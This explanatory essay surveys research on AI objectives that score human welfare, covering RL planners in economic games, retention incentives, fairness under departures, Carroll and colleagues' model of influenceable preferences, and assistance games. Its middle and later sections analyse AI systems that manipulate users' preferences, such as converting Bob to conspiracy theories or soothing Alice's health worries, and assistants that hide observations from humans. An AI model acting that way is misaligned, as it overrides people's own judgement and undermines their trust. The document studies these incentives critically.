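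The planner was also harsher when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) tested this in an earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, by feeding the planner false information about the pool in simulated games. The planner behaved much like the proportional rule when they understated the pool by 90%, and made more equal offers when they overstated it.

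The published paper also argues that the planner led and the players followed, because the planner's offers were most closely related to what players gave back in the same round, rather than the round before. This is weak evidence of coaxing, since players cannot give back more than they have received, so larger offers would go with larger returns anyway. The generous offers after an exclusion are stronger evidence, because an excluded player had nothing to give back and so had done nothing to earn them. The most likely reason for these offers is their effect on what the player does next.

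The supplementary results in the 2024 version show that the planner sometimes cut off players who had just given back a sizeable amount, not only free riders. Its objective allowed this because it was a total across players. In principle, the planner could have scored as well by giving the whole pool to one reliable player and nothing to the rest. If that player gave back 143 units, they would keep 57, exactly what four players would keep between them.

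The planner may have kept all four players in so many of its games partly because of how people play when they are alone. In simulations, single players who kept the pool going tended to give back more than it needed, and anything above 200 units was wasted. If so, including everyone was a means to higher earnings, as FAIR's generosity was. Among the planner's games that lasted all 40 rounds, those with higher earnings were also more equal. But when the researchers added a term for equality to the objective of a later version of the planner, simulated players ended up more equal and earned less.

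### A rule that people could understand

The researchers then tried to capture the strategy in a formula. They kept the same rule but let the weight w depend on the pool, setting w = (pool/200)^22. When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units w falls to about 0.32, and at 180 to about 0.10, so the rule is close to proportional until the pool is nearly full. Once it is, the rule brings excluded players back with offers large enough to be useful.

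In a second experiment, players earned more under both this simple rule and the trained planner than under the proportional rule. Earnings did not differ significantly between the simple rule and the planner, but the simple rule produced less inequality. The researchers then trained a new planner on the larger set of games they had collected. In a third experiment, players earned somewhat more under the new planner than under the simple rule, again with more inequality.

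Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play with it again. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the trained planner's goal, and this may account for some of the difference in ratings. Even so, people who had earned slightly more under the planner liked it less, which counts against treating earnings as the whole of welfare.

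### Rearranging who meets whom

In a different game, a planner learned to treat uncooperative people more gently. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) put 16 people in a network for 15 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperated, paying 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.10, or defected and paid nothing. The planner then recommended making or breaking links between players, who could accept or refuse. Its training objective combined the players' capital with a measure of how good its recommendations were.

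Groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%. By the last round the rates had diverged:

| Who changed the links | Final cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody (static network) | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| A rule that separated cooperators from defectors | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 77.7% |

The trained planner almost always recommended linking cooperators to each other and cutting links between defectors. Early in the game it also linked many defectors to cooperators, but later it protected the cooperators more. Defectors ended up in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators.

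The payoffs partly explain why this planner was more forgiving than the one that managed the pool. In each round, a cooperator linked to a defector loses 0.05 and the defector gains 0.10. The group therefore gains 0.05, and breaking the link immediately lowers total welfare. A link between two defectors produces nothing, so breaking it doesn't reduce welfare. In the pool game, by contrast, any unit offered to a player who keeps it cannot grow.

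The planner could therefore raise welfare without changing anyone's behaviour, by giving cooperators more neighbours. But the cooperation rate, which measures behaviour, rose. McKee and colleagues also tested whether a dense network was enough to raise cooperation. One alternative planner produced about as many links as the trained planner but ignored who had cooperated, and another made as many links as it could. Cooperation fell under both. A simple rule modelled on the trained planner's leniency did about as well as the original. It recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last.

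Higher earnings don't explain why people cooperated more, since defectors still earned at least as much as cooperators on average. The researchers suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform may have led people to cooperate more. The planner didn't need a theory of people's motives, because it had learned from simulated players, fitted to real people's choices, that certain neighbourhoods were associated with more cooperation.

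### What an extra round is worth

Neither planner could keep anyone at the screen after the session ended. Most services have no fixed end, so participation can become the easiest thing to improve.

Suppose someone gains b in every period in which they take part, and after each period they stay for another with probability q. They are certain to be there for the first period, there for the second with probability q, for the third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of periods is

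1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1/(1 − q)

and the expected total gain is b/(1 − q). If q is 0.90, the person stays for 10 periods on average. If q is 0.95, they stay for 20. Raising q by five percentage points therefore doubles the total, which is as good for the score as making every single period twice as beneficial. It is often much easier to do. A reminder at the right moment might persuade a few more people to come back, whereas few services know how to double the good they do.

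The gain from raising retention is also largest for the services that people are already least likely to leave. Raising q by one percentage point increases the total by 11% when q is 0.90 and by 25% when it is 0.95, and doubles the total when q is 0.98.

A short horizon weakens this effect. If only the first five periods count, raising q from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the expected number of periods from 4.1 to 4.5, a gain of about 10%. If only the present period counts, retention adds nothing to the score.

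So far the calculation assigns zero welfare to anyone who leaves. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports a large experiment on a social media platform, similarly sets the value of its outcomes to zero for users who stop coming. This is reasonable when the question is what people do on the platform, but it would be absurd as a description of their lives, because most people who close an app go and do something else.

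Let v be what the person would gain elsewhere in the same period. If the objective counts their welfare wherever they are, an extra period in the service is worth b − v. For example, suppose a chess app gives someone 2 units of wellbeing an evening, when an evening with friends would give them 3. If the score covers only the time spent in the app, raising q from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 10 evenings at 2 units each, a gain of 20. If the score covers the person's whole life, the same change loses 1 unit on each of those evenings, or 10 in total. The app does the person good in both cases, since b is positive, but they would be better off with their friends.

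The reward for keeping someone thus depends on whose welfare the objective counts, and when:

| What the score counts | Keeping a person raises it when |
|---|---|
| Total welfare of people while they take part | b is above 0 |
| Average welfare of the people taking part | b is above the average for the others |
| Everyone's welfare, whether or not they take part | b is above v |

Maximising group welfare and keeping people taking part can conflict in either direction. Suppose someone is miserable in a support group (b = −1) but would be even more miserable alone (v = −3). A score based on members' total or average welfare improves if that person leaves, even though leaving harms them.

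A score that counts only what happens within the service can also improve when a person's alternatives get worse. The chess player will probably play more chess if their friends drift away. An objective that counts only hours in the app doesn't penalise this loss, and it even gives the app some incentive to contribute to it. Counting the person's whole life removes that incentive, but v is very hard to measure, and the service usually has no data about the time people spend away from it.

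### Fairness among those who stay

Fairness objectives also depend on who is counted. Suppose a tutoring service has two groups of 100 pupils. Everyone in group A rates their progress at 7. In group B, 50 pupils rate it at 7 and 50 at 3, for an average of 5, so the gap between the groups is 2. If the 50 struggling pupils in group B give up, the gap among those who remain falls to 0 and the service's overall average rises from 6 to 7, even though no pupil is doing any better.

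Koster and colleagues avoided this error within their games by calculating the Gini coefficient from all four players' totals, including those of players the planner had excluded. If they had counted only active players, a proportional game with one player left would have had a Gini coefficient of 0, or perfect equality. But they left out the roughly 10% of games in which a participant dropped out of the experiment. Leaving out those games would make a rule look better than it was if the rule drove more people to quit.

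Researchers can check for this kind of distortion by following up the people who left. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) examines a shrinking disparity between minority and nonminority drivers on an online platform. To see whether selective departures might explain the narrowing, the researchers later checked the drivers' profiles for new reviews. They found no evidence that minority newcomers had left more often than other newcomers.

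In other settings, departures are a serious problem, and a system can cause them without any incentive to do so. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied systems that a developer repeatedly retrains on data from current users, such as speech recognisers. They assumed that people are more likely to leave when the system makes more errors for them. A minority group that gets worse service then shrinks and supplies less data, so the next version of the system serves it even worse.

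In one of their simulations, a classifier began with similar, high accuracy for two groups of the same size. By chance, one group then supplied slightly less data. Retraining to minimise the average error favoured the other group a little, which widened the gap in data and made the next retraining favour that group more. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the group that had first supplied less. The training never took future rounds into account, so it couldn't have been driving people out on purpose. But a planner that did look ahead, and was scored on the average error among remaining users, could improve its score through such departures.

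The participation formula also applies in these models. If a fixed number of people join in each period, the user count settles at the number of newcomers per period divided by 1 − q. If two groups each gain 10 newcomers a week, the one with q = 0.95 settles at 200 members and the one with q = 0.90 at 100, so a modest difference in how likely people are to stay gives the first group twice the representation of the second.

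Hashimoto and colleagues proposed training on the worst-served users instead of the average, using a method that doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. To test it, they asked online workers to type tweets using an autocomplete system. Some tweets were in African-American English, the minority dialect in the test, and others in Standard American English. For the minority dialect, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who said they would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. By the formula, that doubles the expected stay, from 3.3 periods to 6.7. But these figures come from a survey, and the researchers simulated the departures, so the test doesn't establish how long real users would have stayed.

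Adding an ordinary fairness rule may not help. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) analysed a system that minimises its average error in each period while giving both groups the same threshold, rate of positive decisions or rate of false positives. Under fairly mild assumptions about when people leave, each of these rules could make the imbalance between the groups grow, until in some cases one group had almost disappeared. If people leave because of errors, the rule that works is the one that equalises errors, since it also equalises departures. A fairness rule therefore has to match people's reasons for leaving, which a developer may not know.

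A gap between groups can also close because everyone leaves. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, point out that if all groups dwindle to nothing together, a test that measures only the differences between them will not detect a problem. They instead define fairness as participation in every group approaching 100%. This definition rules out that case, but it also makes the fairness objective reward retention. In their model this does no harm, because whether people stay tends to depend on whether the system gets things right for them. Outside the model, someone may leave because they have finished or have found something better. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) allows for people finding something better by letting groups divide their participation among several competing services.

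Dating platforms are the clearest case in which a user's leaving can be a success. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of these platforms care more about keeping users than about matches or fairness, and so should maximise retention directly. Its algorithm estimates how much each extra match would raise a person's probability of staying, and gives scarce matches to the people whose probability would rise most. In simulations, it kept more users than an algorithm that maximised matches, while making only about 70% as many matches. It also kept the most users in simulations based on data from a large Japanese dating service.

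This often helps people whom other algorithms neglect, since a first match does more than a tenth match to keep someone from giving up. But in the platform data, users counted as retained if they logged in again the following month, so someone who met a partner and deleted the app would count as a loss. Someone who was certain to stay anyway would get little priority for another match. Kishimoto and colleagues say openly that their aim is the platform's revenue and survival, but it would be a mistake for a developer to use the same measure as a stand-in for users' welfare.

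### What the players knew

This is at most a mild criticism of the planners for the pool and the network, since they made groups richer and the players had agreed to spend the time. Sessions in the pool game took about 15 to 35 minutes and paid around £15 an hour on average. The network game took 26.5 minutes on average and paid $11.79. The planners couldn't prolong a session and so take time from whatever else the players might have been doing. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training a system on a welfare objective can lead it to change people's behaviour to their benefit, but not evidence about a system that can also influence how much time people spend with it.

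The gains were also for the group as a whole. A player whom the planner cut off for five rounds earned nothing in those rounds, and a higher group total does not prove that this player came out ahead.

All the participants gave informed consent. In the first pool experiment, they learned the rules and how they would be paid, but were not told the strategy of the "manager" who made the offers. In later experiments, people who played with the trained planner read that it aimed to help "all players make the maximum amount of money possible". The researchers had trained it on a slightly different objective, the sum of everyone's earnings. Cutting off one player could increase that sum, even though a player with no offer could only wait.

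People in the network game had more control, because they could refuse any recommendation. They had also passed a test on the rules before playing. McKee and colleagues suggest that future systems might let people opt out of dealing with the planner entirely. Consent to a study may or may not amount to consent to a strategy that nobody has described, which is a question for the ethics of paternalism.

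Another way to give people a say is to let them judge the planner. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that includes a planner trained to win players' votes instead of maximising their earnings. In a game about contributing to a common fund, it won more votes than either the rules the researchers devised or human players acting as the planner. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that such systems are not ready for real-world use, and that majority voting can override legitimate minority views. In a four-player game, for example, three players could vote for a rule that shuts out the fourth.

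## Measuring welfare when preferences can be changed

Asking people to judge a system works less well when the system can change their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food.

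It is already unclear which Alice the assistant should obey, and the question gets harder if the assistant helped change her mind. Suppose its training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than months of encouragement to eat well, so the assistant learns to soothe her. She ends up enjoying fast food without guilt, and her satisfaction is real. But the Alice who gave the first instruction might have been horrified and called this manipulation.

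The walking app's score hid this difficulty. It added up a user's daily ratings as if a 7 after the nagging meant the same as a 7 before it. If the app changes what the user thinks a good day is, ratings may rise because the user's life has improved or because the user's standards have dropped.

### One event, several scores

Researchers usually model a task with many steps as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives every step a number. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person who does the judging:

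```
M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S     the possible states of the world
Θ     the cognitive states the person could come to have
A     the actions open to the system
T     the probability of each next pair (s', θ'), given s, θ and the action
R_θ   a separate reward function for each θ in Θ
```

A cognitive state θ covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the system does. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can receive different scores. Alice might rate the same burger −10 when she makes the resolution and +5 after she gives it up.

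A single reward function can treat Alice's outlook as one more fact about the world. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a function either scores each moment by Alice's outlook at that moment, which is only one possible choice, or leaves open which outlook to use.

Sometimes one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, so the choice of reward function doesn't matter. If there is no such policy, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which reward functions count before any policy can be called best.

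People's preferences also change without AI, so measuring AI influence requires a baseline. This baseline, the natural reward evolution, is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that a person would go through if the system always did nothing. A policy influences the person's reward function if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the reward function. Unlike the definition of an instrumental control incentive, this definition includes influence that is only a side effect of scoring well.

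The baseline is harder to define in practice than in theory, because a news feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Converting Bob

Their main example has a system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist in the next step. Leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. The payoffs are:

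| What the system does | Score by natural Bob | Score by converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Each column also covers situations in which Bob has the other outlook. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best according to both columns, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

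Now suppose the objective scores each step by Bob as he is at that step. The first showing scores −100, because natural Bob is the judge. Each later showing scores +100. Over H steps, the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

while leaving him alone scores 10H. Over two steps, conversion scores 0 and inaction 20. Over three, conversion scores 100 and inaction 30, and over thirty the totals are 2,800 and 300. So conversion wins as soon as H exceeds 2. It would do so even if inaction scored 0 at each step, since the two options would then tie at H = 2.

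Converted Bob's ratings are sincere, so better measurement of his satisfaction would not remove the incentive.

### Why a long horizon favours influence

The walking app and Bob follow the same pattern, in which influence reduces reward at first and adds a little at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about this pattern in their Theorem 1. The theorem assumes that the person has two possible cognitive states, original (θ₀) and changed (θ₁), that the world has finitely many states, and that every action has a deterministic effect. It also assumes that, in some situation the system can reach, one action permanently changes the person. As with Bob, the objective scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step.

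Let r̄ be the average score per step in the very long run. Let s₀ be the starting state, s₁ the state just after the change, and Π₀ the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some positive number ε there is a policy π such that

```
r̄(π, s₁, θ₁)  −  max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀)  >  ε        (maximum over all π₀ in Π₀)
```

If the system can average a higher score with the changed person than it ever could with the original one, then every optimal policy changes the person, provided the horizon is long enough.

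This is because the loss from making the change is bounded, while the gain keeps growing with the number of steps. With finitely many states and no randomness, a fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle, and the steps before the cycle add only a bounded amount to the total. If the change takes k steps and loses at most C in total, the advantage over H steps is at least about ε(H − k) − C. This is positive once H exceeds k + C/ε, so a large enough H outweighs even the large C of a very unpleasant change.

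The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because leaving him alone undoes his conversion. The system gets the same result by showing him the material at every step. If the conversion were permanent, the long-run averages would be 100 with conversion and 10 without it, and the theorem would apply.

The theorem does not require either version of the person to approve of the change. In another of the paper's examples, both versions prefer to be left alone. The original person scores being left alone at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone scores 50, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping scores 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. There is no normative ambiguity, since both reward functions recommend inaction, but the objective still favours influence because it raises the scores the person gives. Carroll and colleagues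 think the system should respect the preference that both versions share.

As with the walking app, the rewarded influence may be harmless. If the gain per step is small, the "sufficiently long" horizon may also be longer than any real product's.

### Four possible judges

Scoring each step by the person of the moment is one answer to the question of whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Four of them are attempts to avoid or limit influence, and the others each appoint a judge:

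| Judge | Score for step t | Reason for choosing this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | R_θt | They are the one living through the moment |
| Final self | R_θH | They know how everything turned out |
| Initial self | R_θ0 | The system cannot have influenced them yet |
| Privileged self | R_θ* | Their judgement is the correct one |

The present self is the judge in Theorem 1. In a milder example than Bob's, a robot helps a human player in a version of the cooking video game Overcooked. The player at first enjoys only the delivery of finished soups, but comes to enjoy whatever job they do. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loves handling onions has more to enjoy than one who loves handling plates. A robot scored on the player's enjoyment at each moment can therefore raise its score by blocking the plates until the player gives up and starts on the onions.

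Judging by the final self's preferences relies on hindsight, which often improves judgement. But it also gives the system the most freedom to influence the person, because the objective ignores every earlier objection. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, the resulting Bob scores that single step 100, whereas natural Bob would have scored being left alone 10. Alice's satisfaction at the end is similarly weak evidence, because her assistant produced it.

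Carroll and colleagues use an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* to challenge the idea that judging welfare by the initial self's preferences is safer. That standard seems safer because a system that gets no credit for pleasing later selves seems to have no reason to create them. In the example, a man called Derek has one great ambition, which is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did live as a poet, he would come to hate it.

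By the initial Derek's standards, the assistant should get him writing and keep him writing. Once he is a poet, Derek rates every step −10, but the objective doesn't count those ratings, however long this lasts. The assistant also changes his preferences, although it isn't rewarded for the change itself, which comes with the life the initial Derek wanted. Because the objective always uses his initial preferences, Derek can't release himself from his old ambition by saying he has had enough.

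In Derek's case, the plan stays fixed while his preferences change. An initial-self objective can also lock in the preferences themselves, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants. The best way for the system to meet its objective is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he began to doubt them, the system would try to restore his belief, whatever he now wanted. Asking him again every month might not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories if he still believed them. In the cooking game, a robot that serves the player's initial taste for plates has a reason to stop the player from picking up an onion, because the player might find that they like it.

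The remaining option is to judge welfare by a privileged self, which might be the person when calm, impartial and fully informed. There would be nothing wrong with this answer if that self took everything into account. But nobody can observe a perfectly informed Alice, so a developer has to decide what she would think, and will sometimes get it wrong.

A judge who is right about the goal can still reward influence that leaves the person worse off. In a deliberately artificial example from the paper, someone wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because they always drink one less than they aim for. An assistant can make them anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that they drink two. This raises the score from −1 to 0 by their original standard. By their new standard, they score the same day at −5, because they are still falling short and are also worried.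 A better privileged judge would count the worry too, but the developer would then have to know in advance everything that matters.

The table below compares the best policies over at least three steps for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and Derek, who starts out ambitious.

| Judge | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final self | Convert him | Get him writing, but stop at the last step |
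| Initial self | Leave him alone | Get him writing and keep him at it |
| Privileged: the original outlook | Leave him alone | Get him writing and keep him at it |
| Privileged: the changed outlook | Convert him | Leave him alone |

None of these judges would have the system leave both men alone. When the final self is the judge, the odd policy for Derek probably arises because stopping at the last step brings back the ambitious Derek, who then approves of the earlier poetry.

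### Choosing for a changed self

Versions of this problem predate AI assistants. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit land and means to give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to, and in middle age he does ask. Parfit suggests that she may see the promise as made to the young man and think the older man cannot release her from it.

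The wife is in much the same position as Alice's assistant when the fast-food order arrives, except that she did nothing to weaken her husband's ideals. If she had spent twenty years talking him out of them, his request would be much weaker evidence that she should give in.

*Reasons and Persons* later contrasted two theories of what it is rational to do. Under the present-aim theory, people should act on their current aims, without giving special weight to aims they will have later. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the initial-self objective, since a plan starts in the present. Under the self-interest theory, people should do what will be best for them in the long run. This theory is harder to turn into an objective, because the different selves disagree about what is best.

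In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people unintentionally adjust to fit what they can get. The title refers to Aesop's fox, which can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, the fox has lost nothing, and neither has someone who has stopped wanting an education because nobody would let them have one.

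When people have adaptive preferences, a system can meet a benevolent objective by changing what they want, which can be easier than helping them get it. Suppose a coaching app scores runners by how close they come to the distance they want to run. A runner who wants to run 10 km but can manage only 6 has a shortfall of 4 km. Months of training might reduce the shortfall to 1 km, while persuading the runner that 6 km is plenty reduces it to 0 in an afternoon. This isn't always bad, because a runner with a ruined knee may be much better off with a smaller ambition, but it improves the score just as much when the knee is healthy.

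Perhaps it is a mistake to evaluate a choice by the preferences of a single self. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) considers several rival solutions, including the idea that a person has one true utility function behind all the changes, which resembles the privileged self. Pettigrew instead treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. Each self evaluates the options, and the person chooses by a weighted average of their evaluations. Pettigrew wrote the book after a long struggle over whether to adopt a child, a choice that would change the values by which he would later judge it.

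For Bob, the answer then depends on how much weight each version of him gets. If converted Bob has weight w and natural Bob has weight 1 − w, always showing him conspiracy theories scores −100(1 − w) + 100w per step, and always leaving him alone scores 10(1 − w) − 100w. Showing him conspiracy theories scores higher when w is above about 0.35.

If we weight each self by how long it exists, which might seem fair, the system controls the weights. If it converts Bob immediately, natural Bob lasts for one step out of H and converted Bob for the rest, so the weighted average multiplied by H is −100 + 100(H − 1). This is the same as the present-self objective, so it creates the same incentive.

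A project summary from the University of Bristol likens Pettigrew's task to combining the judgements of climate scientists about future sea levels. The comparison doesn't fit cases of influence, because a choice about Bob's future also determines which future selves he will have, while a panel's conclusions don't change who is on it. Carroll and colleagues see two further problems. Someone who reconsiders the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans. And if Bob's present evaluation already includes how much he cares about the wishes of the conspiracy theorist he might become, a separate weight would count this twice.

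Pettigrew has also written about nudges that change people's values, after which they approve of the nudge only because it changed them. The same problem arises when welfare is measured by the final self's preferences, and it affects whether such influence is legitimate as well as how to score it. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew says that philosophers had discussed at length how changing preferences affect rational choice, but had hardly considered how they affect autonomy.

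### Are the numbers rigged?

A sceptic could say that Bob's example proves little because its inventors chose the payoffs. To see how much depends on them, let c be the cost of the first showing by natural Bob's standards, g the value of each later showing to converted Bob, and n the value to natural Bob of being left alone. Conversion beats inaction when −c + g(H − 1) > nH. If g is greater than n, this means

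H > (c + g)/(g − n)

With the paper's numbers, the threshold is 200/90, or about 2.2 steps. If natural Bob minded the first showing a hundred times as much, conversion would still score higher from the 113th step, so the size of his initial horror affects only how long conversion takes to score higher. If g is no greater than n, it never does. The example therefore depends on converted Bob enjoying his conspiracy theories more than natural Bob enjoys being left in peace. That may be false of many believers, since the theories are often frightening, but if a system can influence people in many ways, only one of them has to meet the condition.

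A defender of the present-self objective could more boldly reply that, if the numbers are right, conversion does give Bob a better life overall, and our discomfort is a prejudice against conspiracy theorists. On this view, if conversion would be a disaster for Bob, natural Bob should have reported a bigger number to reflect that.

Carroll and colleagues answer that this invites both Bobs to vote strategically. To prevent his conversion over thirty steps, natural Bob would have to score the first showing at −2,600 or lower. If he says −5,000 to be safe, converted Bob can restore the incentive by raising his own score from 100 to 183 a step, natural Bob can then respond, and so on without end. The defender must also assume that welfare simply adds up over time and that the two Bobs use the same scale, and philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The example of the strict and generous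 markers shows why the second matters. There would be a serious case for the change if the generous marker's 25 meant a life five times as good as one the strict marker scores at 5, but not if it reflected only a habit of giving high marks.

The defender's reply works only with perfect measurements of welfare, which no system has. In practice, the measurements would come from the developer's method for learning what Bob wants, and such methods pick up moods, biases and mistakes along with preferences.

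The paper's most interesting reply is an example that is mathematically identical to Bob's but tells a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she scores them at 100 and −100, and wants the nudges even for times when she is tired. Yet many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would let the trainer nudge Diana.

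If they are right about both cases, no formula that uses only the payoffs and the transitions can give the right answer in both, because it must treat them alike. The difference has to come from something the model leaves out, such as whether what Bob comes to believe is true, or the fact that most people who exercise are later glad they did.

The model should then include those things, and for one app with one purpose that may be feasible. A fitness company can decide that energised Diana is the better judge and give her a way to switch the nudges off. But a general-purpose assistant may affect someone's hobbies, politics, friendships and faith, and its developer can't settle each case by hand. So the argument is a stronger objection to a universal formula than to careful design for particular cases. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful for a similar reason, because people usually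 find acceptable ways to help friends whose wants keep changing, without a theory of how to do it.

### Keeping up with people, or guiding them

Later researchers have mostly accepted that preferences change and asked how systems should respond. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes studies that aim to keep systems responsive to gradual changes in norms and expectations instead of tying them to a snapshot of preferences. This avoids the kind of lock-in that comes from serving the initial self. But a system that always follows people's latest preferences comes close to serving the present self, so Theorem 1 becomes a concern over a long horizon. The survey also covers a proposal to evaluate people's satisfaction over whole sequences of events instead of single outputs, but this still requires someone to decide which self's evaluation to use.

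Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the dynamic-reward model but argue that one objective proposed by Carroll and colleagues is too cautious. That objective permits only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could have. Inaction always meets this condition, and Kanwal and Tran expect that it would often be the recommended policy in real situations. They consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, so they think it should be governed. They propose that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, within limits on how it may change the person.

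One limit caps the total conflict over time between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another requires that the person, looking back from their final state, not be too dissatisfied with what happened. Both make sense for a user who regrets their evenings on an app, but they would allow Bob's conversion. Converted Bob scores every showing at 100, including the first, so he has no regrets. If his values and identity changed along with his wants, he has no inner conflict either.

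Kanwal and Tran's other conditions would have to protect Bob. These require that changes in values be epistemically grounded and bounded against manipulation. The first condition is easier to state in their model because it represents beliefs separately from preferences, whereas Carroll and colleagues put both into the cognitive state. Much of what is wrong with Bob's conversion is that he comes to believe false things, and a developer can object to that without deciding whether Bob is a better judge before or after it. Derek is a harder case because by the time he hates being a poet, he knows exactly what it is like.

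## Assistants that share a person's goals exactly

FAIR was scored only on the gap in earnings, the pool planner on a group total, and the system that converted Bob on ratings from whichever version of Bob was present. None of these is quite what the people involved wanted, so the strongest reply to the argument is that the designers chose the wrong goals. An assistant whose goals exactly matched a person's would seem to have no incentive to influence that person.

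If a person's preferences are fixed and the assistant is scored by those same preferences, it gains nothing by trying to change them. This removes one motive for influencing the person, but it sets aside the problem of preferences that change. People also still lack information and make mistakes, so what they believe and do still affects how well things go for them.

### One reward for two players

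An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who receive the same reward. Only the human knows the preferences that the reward depends on. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes a simple repeated version. In each round, the human has a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and takes an action a_H. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds with an action a_A. Both then receive r(a_H, a_A; θ), a number between 0 and 1.

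The human's action both advances the task and gives the robot information about the goal. For example, someone who puts a tent in the car loads the car and also shows a robot helper what kind of holiday this is. A pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, is optimal if no other pair earns a higher average reward.

Finding optimal pairs is computationally intractable in general, so the game is more useful as a test case than as a practical design. Because the assistant and the human have the same goals in the game, any reason the assistant has to influence the human must come from something other than conflicting goals.

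### Hiding things from someone you agree with

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) studies games in which each player sees only part of the world. In the paper, an assistant's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if you could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, but not the reverse. For example, a sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy, because anyone who has the sharp one can blur it.

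The researchers found three reasons for an ideal assistant to interfere. One is to pass on what it privately knows. In their example, a programmer lists which of the ten versions of CUDA, a software package, are available. Some of the available versions work with the programmer's other software, but only the assistant can see which ones. It can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Installing a version that works scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

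The assistant's best policy is to remove every version that doesn't work, so that the programmer can pick anything left on the list and score 1. If four of the ten versions worked and the assistant removed none, a random pick would score 0.4 on average. In this game, the assistant interferes under every optimal pair of policies.

This seems to contradict the fact that a single decision-maker who chooses well can never lose by having more information. Emmons and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction by looking at the whole policy. Each removal deletes information, but a programmer who knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work learns more from the short list than from the long one. In their second sense, a policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the world would give more information to a human who knows which policy the assistant follows.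 They prove that every assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies with no interference of this kind. Roughly, if a more informative policy exists, the assistant can switch to it, and the human can do at least as well as before by ignoring the extra information.

Even single interfering actions become unnecessary if the assistant has no private information, or if it can freely tell the human everything it knows. In the example, it would just tell the programmer which version to install. Emmons and colleagues don't think this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

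### Learning what someone wants

The second reason for interfering is to learn the human's preferences. In another of their examples, a user chooses one of two computers in a cluster to run a job. Some computers specialise in graphics chips and others in ordinary processors, made by either Intel or AMD. The user cares a lot about the type and a little about the brand. The assistant will later have to choose a type for the user.

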